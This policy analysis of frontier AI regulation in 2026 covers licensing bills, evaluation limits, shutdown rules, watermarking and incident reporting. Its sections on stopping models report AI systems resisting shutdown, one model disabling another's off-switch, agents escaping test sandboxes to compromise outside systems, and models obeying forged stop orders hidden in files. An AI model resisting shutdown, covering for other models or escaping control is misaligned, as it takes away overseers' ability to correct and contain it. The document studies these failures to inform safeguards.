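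Doubts about the UN also lowered some scores. One respondent thought unscheduled inspections were a good idea but gave them an 8, which falls outside the 47%, because the UN might not be able to carry them out. Another objected to the inspections themselves because companies would want to protect their competitive edge.

The most useful criticism came from a respondent who thought proof of safety was essential but found "safety" too vague. They suggested starting with red lines, such as self-replication and advising terrorists on designing biological weapons, and requiring formal proofs that a system would not cross them. Another respondent doubted that anyone could prove an AGI is aligned, since people can't prove this even about each other.

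Red lines would make a licence much clearer. A developer would know what to test for, and a licensing authority that refused a licence would have to name the line the model had crossed. Formal proof that a model will not cross a line would require a mathematical definition of the forbidden behaviour. Engineers could perhaps define copying a set of weights to another server, but nobody can write down every answer that would help a terrorist. For most red lines, the authority would have to settle for test results.

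### The American proposals

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It ran to 269 pages and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

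The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves the first decision about releasing a model to the company, and the model does not need a government license. A large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model. The very largest developers must also hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

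The bill would still let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would have ruled out much of the improvisation of June.

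The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version doesn't override stronger state laws.

Senator Mark Warner proposed the Secure AI Act in July. It would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding point out that the company would need no approval and would not have to fix anything the agency found. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing after 21 days. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, is weaker still on paper, since companies choose whether to offer a model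 for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

In September, senators were discussing a stronger bipartisan plan. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

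On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require 45 days of access before release. He used a procedure that any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

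Two stricter proposals appeared in the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues single out the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

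| Measure | Before release | Government's power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer assesses the risks, and signatories report them | Can restrict, withdraw or recall the model | In force; the code is voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | Company may offer up to 30 days' access | None in the order, though officials have restricted models in practice | In force; voluntary |
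| Secure AI Act | NSA gets at least 21 days' access | None | Proposed in July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | 45 days' access | Not an approval by access alone | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer follows its own framework; verifiers assess the largest developers | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; since revised |
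| MONITOR Act | Government approves the model | Full licence | New Senate bill |

Amodei's position is close to that of the stricter bills. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for mandatory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protection against political favouritism. That protection has looked more important since August, when a federal court in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

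### What a test can prove

If evaluators get a model to produce working instructions for a biological weapon, they have shown that it can. If they try a thousand times and fail, they have shown much less. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success. The chance of no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 failed attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%. If users made 100,000 similar attempts a day, as many as 100 a day might succeed. The calculation also assumes that users try the same kinds of things as the evaluators, but somebody may later invent a better prompt or connect the model to a tool that makes it more capable.

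Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results don't guarantee good behaviour with customers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by examining records of ordinary use as well as staged tests.

Supporters of licensing can reply that regulators never prove the absence of danger. A medicines agency approves a drug when its benefits seem to outweigh its risks, keeps collecting reports, and withdraws the drug if it turns out to be worse than expected. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a similar standard for the verifiers, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

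This standard is easier to meet than proof of safety, but it can permit very large gambles. Suppose a model should save 100,000 lives through medical research and has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so the model passes easily. If the chance is really 10%, the expected loss equals the benefit and the model fails. Tests can show that the model helps an attacker, but they can't establish whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 10%, so the result would depend largely on the verifier's guess.

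A company that stands to earn billions from a model has a strong incentive to overestimate its benefits. Red lines are harder to manipulate this way, because no amount of expected benefit justifies crossing one. A sensible law might set red lines for the few worst dangers and weigh benefits against risks for the rest.

### Use inside the company

A rule on release applies too late to prevent some dangers. In the invented example, the company finishes its model in January and plans to release it in April. Under a 21-day access rule, the government might not see it until March. By then, employees could have used it for two months to write code and design its successor. The weights would have been open to theft all that time, and the model might have had access to the company's own systems.

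AI systems already pose a danger inside the companies that develop them. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July, one of them, Representative Erin Houchin, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Requiring a licence for public release would not have prevented this.

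An authority that tried to remedy this by licensing internal use as well would soon fall behind, because a developer may try many versions of a model before it chooses one to sell. The July text of the FRONTIER Act instead lets a large developer decide when to begin internal use, but requires the developer's framework to cover such decisions and allows the government to suspend that use in an emergency.

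Evaluators who work inside the company could see how staff use an unreleased model, while an outside tester sees only the version the company submits. Amodei proposes "employee-like access" for such evaluators, and Anthropic has begun to work with them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators would also be well placed to check whether a company observes the waiting period Amodei proposes.

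But they need somebody outside the company to report to. An evaluator who finds a serious danger and can tell only the company's managers has no more power than an employee. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require its licensed verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) consider roughly this combination possible for both development and deployment, with constraints that others can verify, report and independently audit.

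ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also proposes that companies report confidentially to the federal government each quarter on how far they have automated their AI research and how people oversee it. They would have four business days to disclose a material change. Quarterly reports would show a trend but arrive too late to stop a particular experiment, so they could supplement embedded evaluators but not replace them.

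### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that offers a model as an online service can switch the service off. If it publishes the weights instead, thousands of people may copy them within hours, and those copies will still work even if the company deletes its own and the authority revokes the licence. Anyone with a copy can also remove safeguards or train the model for a task that the evaluators never considered.

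An authority should therefore judge an open-weight release by what the model could do after modification. Warner's Secure AI Act comes close to this standard by covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. Evaluators can fine-tune the model themselves before release, but they may have only weeks and a limited budget, and other people will have years to modify it.

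A staged release would provide better evidence. The developer could offer the model as a service for six months, fix the problems that users found, and only then apply to publish the weights. This arrangement would fit the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which lists the release of weights as a change that may require another risk assessment. The delay would hold back independent researchers, who need the weights to study a model closely, and small companies that can't afford to train their own. An authority could partly meet the researchers' need by giving them supervised access during the six months.

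In the United States, a licence for open weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, but they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, a rule under which people need official permission before they publish. American courts distrust such rules but don't forbid all of them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film-licensing law, partly because it left exhibitors to challenge a ban and didn't assure them of a prompt court decision. A law that made the government quickly justify each refusal before a judge would have a better chance of surviving.

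### Evaluators and costs

Licensing also needs people who can do the tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors don't yet exist and will take years to develop. Governments have set much shorter deadlines. The FRONTIER Act's July text would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

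If audits are introduced in a hurry, they could look thorough but find little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate, and that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny in several respects than consumer products, company accounts or food. The EU's code of practice excuses a signatory from outside evaluation if it searches properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. This exemption is realistic, but it makes outside evaluation least likely where qualified evaluators are scarcest.

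One reply is that an authority could start with very few evaluators, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. It could concentrate the available evaluators on those companies while universities and testing firms trained more. Governments could also employ evaluators directly. Amodei would accept either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

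Private evaluators have a conflict of interest. If developers can choose who evaluates them, the most lenient firm may win the most business. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The FRONTIER Act's July text is meant to prevent this. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. It can defend itself by showing that it reported the problem and that the developer failed to act on its advice, so it has a strong reason to report problems in writing.

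*FRONTIER* also requires an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent, which *Congress moves at tech pace* links to lessons from finance. Government evaluators would avoid the commercial conflict of interest but might have a different one, because the government is also a customer. A defence ministry that badly wanted a new model might press the licensing authority to approve it.

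The cost would weigh more heavily on small companies. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 0.2% to the expenses of a company that spends $10 billion on development and 40% to those of one that spends $50 million. The large company might even welcome the rule. One respondent in the Millennium Project's survey warned that embedded governance software would slow start-ups. Opponents of licensing often prefer to regulate how people use AI, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on use can be just as onerous. Such rules move the burden from the developer to its customers, many of which are small businesses.

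The FRONTIER Act would scale its duties to company size to protect smaller developers. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. The annual audit would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Below that level, a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it released the model.

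These limits protect start-ups, but they would let a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply avoid outside verification. The July text makes this gap harder to close because it lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. As algorithms improve, a new company could match today's models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would not cover it at all unless Congress changed the law.

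## Rules on how a deployed system must behave

A behaviour rule applies to a running system no matter how little its developer spent on training it. It can therefore cover a small company's model that falls below every licensing threshold, or a model that changed after passing its tests.

Rules of this kind received most of the highest scores in the Millennium Project's survey. The table gives the share of respondents who scored each rule 9 or 10 out of 10 and groups the rules by what an outsider would have to examine.

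| Rule | Scored 9 or 10 | What an outsider examines | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify as AI, never as a person | 74% | Output | A transcript in which the system claims to be human |
| Do not alter historical records | 66% | Output | An older copy that differs, and a log that links the change to the system |
| Do not disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% | Engineering control | A test in which the system blocks the switch |
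| Allow no operation or changes by unauthorised people or machines | 73% | Engineering control | A change that goes through without valid credentials |
| Pause for evaluation after an unexpected action | 55% | Engineering control | Further activity after an action outside an agreed list |
| Improve or copy itself only under human supervision | 41% | Engineering control | A new version or copy that nobody approved |
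| Do not use subliminal or psychological manipulation | 68% | Purpose or inner state | Design documents that show the aim, or a measured effect on users |
| Have a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% | Purpose or inner state | Nothing that two inspectors would have to agree on |

A regulator can check whether a system falsely claims to be human by using the product as a customer would, without the company's help. The rule on historical records needs better drafting, because as worded it would stop a system from correcting a misspelt name in a hospital file. A workable version would let the system add a correction but require it to keep the original entry.

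To test engineering controls, inspectors need access to a copy of the system so that they can, for example, try to change its settings with a false password. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, describes a real failure of this kind. An agent deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The record of that exchange would be enough to prove a violation.

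Respondents gave 66% support to a rule that an AGI cannot operate its own power switch, and 65% to a rule requiring proof that it shuts down automatically if it breaks a rule. These two rules conflict unless the automatic shutdown runs in separate software that the AGI cannot control. Inspectors could enforce the pause rule only if the developer had listed the permitted actions in advance, because "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected.

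"Supervision" of self-improvement could also become a formality, with an employee approving changes they don't understand. One respondent suggested a stricter rule, under which the AGI could only propose improvements for its developers to consider in the next release and would need explicit approval for any extra computing power. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing each new version with the approval records.

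### Manipulation and compassion

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the objective or the effect, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove what the company intended.

The effect is still hard to attribute. Suppose a company shows one version of a shopping assistant to 10,000 people and another version to 10,000 others, and purchases rise from 3% to 4.5%. The experiment shows that the second version changed behaviour, but clearer prices could have caused the same rise as manipulation. The survey's respondents disagreed about how much manipulation to ban. One pointed out that encouraging healthy habits can count as manipulation, while another wanted to ban every form of it, including situations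 designed to limit people's choices.

Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by banning particular outputs. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid companion chatbot operators from making statements that discourage a user from taking a break. A transcript can prove a violation, but the rule covers only one tactic.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, takes a similar approach. It bans systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An investigator can try to reproduce the outcome without knowing why anyone built the system. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that this ban had begun to apply.

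The request for compassion is too vague to enforce. If a chatbot avoids telling a patient that an illness is probably fatal, one inspector may call that kind and another cruel. A developer could also train a system to sound compassionate, and an inspector could not tell from a transcript whether the compassion was real. One respondent wanted to replace compassion with quantifiable measures because ideas of it differ between cultures. Perez counts thirteen statutes in twelve American states that take a narrower approach, requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts.

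### Disclosure

A chatbot can tell a customer that it is an AI, but the text it writes may reach people who never saw that notice. The survey had a separate item on marking an AGI's output, which 60% of respondents scored 9 or 10. The AI Act also treats disclosure and marking separately. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list four duties under Article 50. "Providers" develop a system and offer it under their own name, and "deployers" are organisations or professionals who use it.

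- Providers must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic images, video, audio and text, except where the system only helps with standard editing or barely changes the input.
- Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features.
- Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

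Each duty has some exception for law enforcement. All four began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in each file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about AI-generated content. Under the EU's law, a platform that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer, and the Commission merely encourages it to preserve the marks that identify content as AI-generated.

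This difference matters when people copy text. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a restaurant review and pastes it into a review site. He knows that he used an AI, so the provider has met its first duty. Any mark in the file's attached data is lost because he copies only the words. He is not a deployer, since his use is personal, and the site only hosts the review. Readers aren't told that an AI wrote it, yet neither he nor the site has broken Article 50.

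A provider can hide a mark in the words themselves. In one common method, software secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model favour one half. A detector then counts the favoured words. A 200-word text by a human should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If a marked text contains 140 favoured words, it is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens by chance. If someone rewrites the text and only 110 favoured words remain, it is only 1.4 standard deviations above. Short texts are also a problem, because about 6% of 20-word human texts would have at least 14 favoured words, which is the same proportion as in the original marked text.

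A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a human wrote the text, or that the provider broke the rule. To prove a violation, a regulator would have to generate text with the provider's system and show that it had no mark.

With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the marking software. The Commission says a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies another's system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. It then has its own duties, while the original provider remains responsible for the original system. This works for a company with a known address but does little about someone who removes the mark and posts the model anonymously.

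California puts more responsibility on the original provider. A provider that knows a licensee has modified its system so that the system can no longer carry the required disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and government lawyers can sue to make it stop.

Enforcement of these rules is recent. By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for four months, and the marking duty had applied to older systems for three days. National authorities enforce Article 50, and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission's non-binding guidelines are meant to shape how they do so. China's internet regulator reported in June 2025 that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. That phase came before the labelling rules took effect and covered many other offences, so the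 figure doesn't show how well companies now label content.

### Whether models stop when told

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to let a human overseer stop the system in a safe state. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven, three of which apply to systems in operation. Besides the AI Act, these are a Korean law that lets government agencies request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and a Vietnamese law that lets authorities require a suspension after a serious incident. Under the AI Act, no public authority can order anyone to press the stop button.

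The EU's requirement is also not yet in effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* lists Article 14, on human oversight, and Article 12, on logs, among the duties with a grace period. These duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

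Researchers have tested whether models let people shut them down. In a 2025 experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems, and the models had to run a command to receive each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next command would start a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

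An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate also fell to 2%.

These results may reflect conflicting instructions more than a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the prompt gave shutdown priority. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

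This is a good reply to the claim that the models had a drive to preserve themselves, but it is less reassuring for a regulator, because an operator in an emergency may not find the right wording. Perez also notes that most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's.

The survey's off-switch rule also forbids an AGI from disabling another AGI's switch. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash did this for a model it had worked well with before. According to one of the researchers, the prompts did not stress finishing the task, so the explanation from the maths experiment may not apply.

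A later test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), inserted a request to stop into records of software work already under way. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six versions of the request at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the authorised operator.

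Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. The table shows the set with the 3.6% rate. Its last two columns come from smaller tests in which the models had no way to check the signature. To forge a request, the researchers hid an order to stop in a file or database result that the model read as part of its task.

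| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped on a forged request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

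Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests to stop, but it also obeyed most forged ones. Qwen ignored all the forged requests, but also almost half of the genuine ones. A law that required models to obey every stop request would help saboteurs, so it should also require a way to verify who sent the request.

In the developers' recordings, about 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine, so verification didn't solve the whole problem. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work first. On the other two sets of tasks, in most failures the model issued its next command without refusing, so an inspector who searched the records only for refusals would miss them.

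Biyani and colleagues tested what a model does after a request arrives, and they blocked its commands, so it could not tamper with a switch. A model that persuaded its operator never to make the request would get a perfect score. To enforce the survey's rule, a regulator would also need tests like the 2025 one, in which the model can interfere with the shutdown.

### A switch outside the model

Even a low failure rate is too high for an emergency control. A model that ignored 0.3% of stop requests would keep working after 30 out of every 10,000 requests. A safer rule would require a switch that works without the model's cooperation.

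*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compared the two approaches on six models. The models stopped when asked in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the surrounding software cut off the work, the work stopped in all 120 runs. The design guaranteed this second result, so it shows only that the software worked with real models. The result would not hold for an agent running outside that software.

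Software can stop an agent because a model produces only text. A separate program turns that text into an email or a payment, and the operator can revoke that program's passwords whatever the model writes. But Perez identifies six places where someone might halt an agent, from the model and its tools down to the chips and power supply, and different companies may control them. If the model's owner shuts it off, a payment order already sent will still go through.

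An agent may also get beyond its operator's control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew where the agents came from. A stop rule that applied only to developers would not cover that situation, so companies whose systems an agent might enter also need the means to cut it off.

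An inspector could check an external off switch by triggering it without warning on a test copy of the system and timing how long the copy keeps acting. Any action after a set deadline would be a violation.

### Switching off an essential service

Stopping a system can itself cause harm, a danger that several of the survey's respondents raised. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order drugs and assign beds, and somebody cuts its power overnight. Half-finished orders remain in the system, and staff may not know which patients have had their medicine. One respondent, who also warned that attackers could exploit the off-switch, suggested switching off separate modules instead of the whole AGI.

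California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Chemical plants offer a model for limiting the damage. An abrupt stop can release the substances it was meant to contain, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. A hospital could likewise block all new actions except a short list of vital ones, transfer current tasks to staff, and then turn the AI agent off.

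A staged shutdown gives a dangerous system more time to act. An agent that can issue 50 commands a second could issue 30,000 more during a ten-minute handover. A sensible law would require an immediate stop when an agent is attacking other systems or its operator has lost control of it, and a staged one otherwise. It would also require essential services to keep a manual backup and practise using it, since an immediate stop is safe only if people can take over. Perez found that none of the 40 instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

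### Usage logs

Many of these violations can be proved only if someone has kept a record. One of the survey's proposals would require users to keep a log "like a flight recorder", detailed enough to recreate a decision. 33% of respondents gave it a 9 or 10. A supporter pointed out that the causes of air crashes were much harder to find before aircraft carried recorders. An opponent called the proposal an open door to privacy violations, and another respondent asked which organisation would receive the data.

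Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. A list of events may not be enough to recreate a decision, because an investigator would need the exact model version, the user's words and every document the system read. Those words and documents could include a patient's symptoms or a client's legal strategy.

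Once such a record exists, people other than safety inspectors will want it. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. Police could also demand these records, and thieves could steal them.

Keeping two logs would reduce the loss of privacy. The first would list each action, the time, the model version and the person who approved it, and inspectors could read it routinely. The second would hold the conversations in encrypted form for a short period, and inspectors could open it only after a serious incident. Inspectors could tell from the action log that an agent had changed a hospital record without permission or carried on after a stop order, but they would need the conversations to tell that a chatbot had manipulated somebody.

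## Duties to report

The logs that would prove a violation stay inside the company unless somebody sends them to a regulator. Legislators have tried to get such information out by requiring developers to announce large training runs, report regularly on risk, and report serious incidents within days, and by protecting employees who speak up when the company does not.

The table compares the European rules with California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

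| | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, after amendments in early 2026 |
| Notice of training | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Trigger for an incident report | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or basic rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death, a catastrophe, or certain deception of the developer by its model | Same definition as SB 53 |
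| Deadline for an incident report | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets, but may share information under confidentiality agreements | Exempt from public records requests | Similar to SB 53 |

### Notice of a training run

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will pass them. The deadline can therefore start before the threshold is passed. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations on 50,000 chips, which together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second. The company knows the size of the run when it settles the plan, so its two weeks start then. The run takes about 29 days and passes the threshold on the sixth. If the two weeks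 started only at that point, the company could wait until day 20 to notify the Commission, with more than two-thirds of the training complete.

The Commission can respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model and adding it to a public list of models with systemic risk. The notice does not give the Commission the power to forbid the training. A company that trains a model only for its own use and never offers it in Europe may not have to notify anyone.

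The United States briefly imposed a similar duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about planned or current training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about how they protected the model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither California nor New York has replaced this duty.

### Regular risk reports

California requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, these summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

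The word "any" weakens the duty, because a company that assesses little has little to summarise. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, write that if a law ties reporting to risk assessments but sets no minimum for them, a company does better by skipping assessments or doing them badly. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

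ARI proposes more specific quarterly disclosures on automated AI research. They would apply to a developer that has begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI borrowed the quarterly schedule and the four-business-day deadline for reporting material changes from US securities law.

Each filing would state what share of the company's computing power goes to autonomous research. Less exact figures, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaced, could only supplement it. The filing would also state what share of the AI's work a human had examined. If AI systems made 40,000 changes to a company's code in one quarter and 120,000 in the next, and staff checked 4,000 each quarter, that share would fall from 10% to 3.3%. A regulator could then see that oversight had weakened even though staff checked as many changes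 as before.

Reporting rules would need to define the computing figure carefully. An AI system might design an experiment in a minute and then use 10,000 chips for a week to run it. The company's figure would depend heavily on whether that week counted as autonomous work.

ARI would keep the filings confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator could send examiners if a filing raised concerns. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone, which removes one reason to distort the figures.

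### Reports of serious incidents

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Three require actual harm: injury or death from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, injury or death from loss of control of a model, and a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

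Arnold and Llerena object that a government would hear about most mass-casualty events without a reporting law. They also argue that officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or made a catastrophe more likely. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt.

A wider definition would bring in more trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, according to the news site Mission Local. But the existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a few dozen extra reports would be almost no work for companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the emergency is over, with the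 full report limited to narrower categories of incidents.

The European code already requires reporting in stages. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

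How soon a company must report depends on when the deadline starts running. The code counts from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and California counts from the discovery of the incident. New York's governor described that state's 72 hours as running from when a developer determines that an incident occurred. On that reading, a company could investigate for six weeks before reaching that conclusion and still file on time. A company in California that recognised an incident at once and took four days to write it up would report much sooner, even though California allows 15 days.

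The bodies that receive reports have different powers. The European Union's AI Office can demand more information and press for corrective measures. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, but it cannot make the developer fix anything. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report. New York's reports will go to a new office inside its financial regulator.

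### Reports by employees

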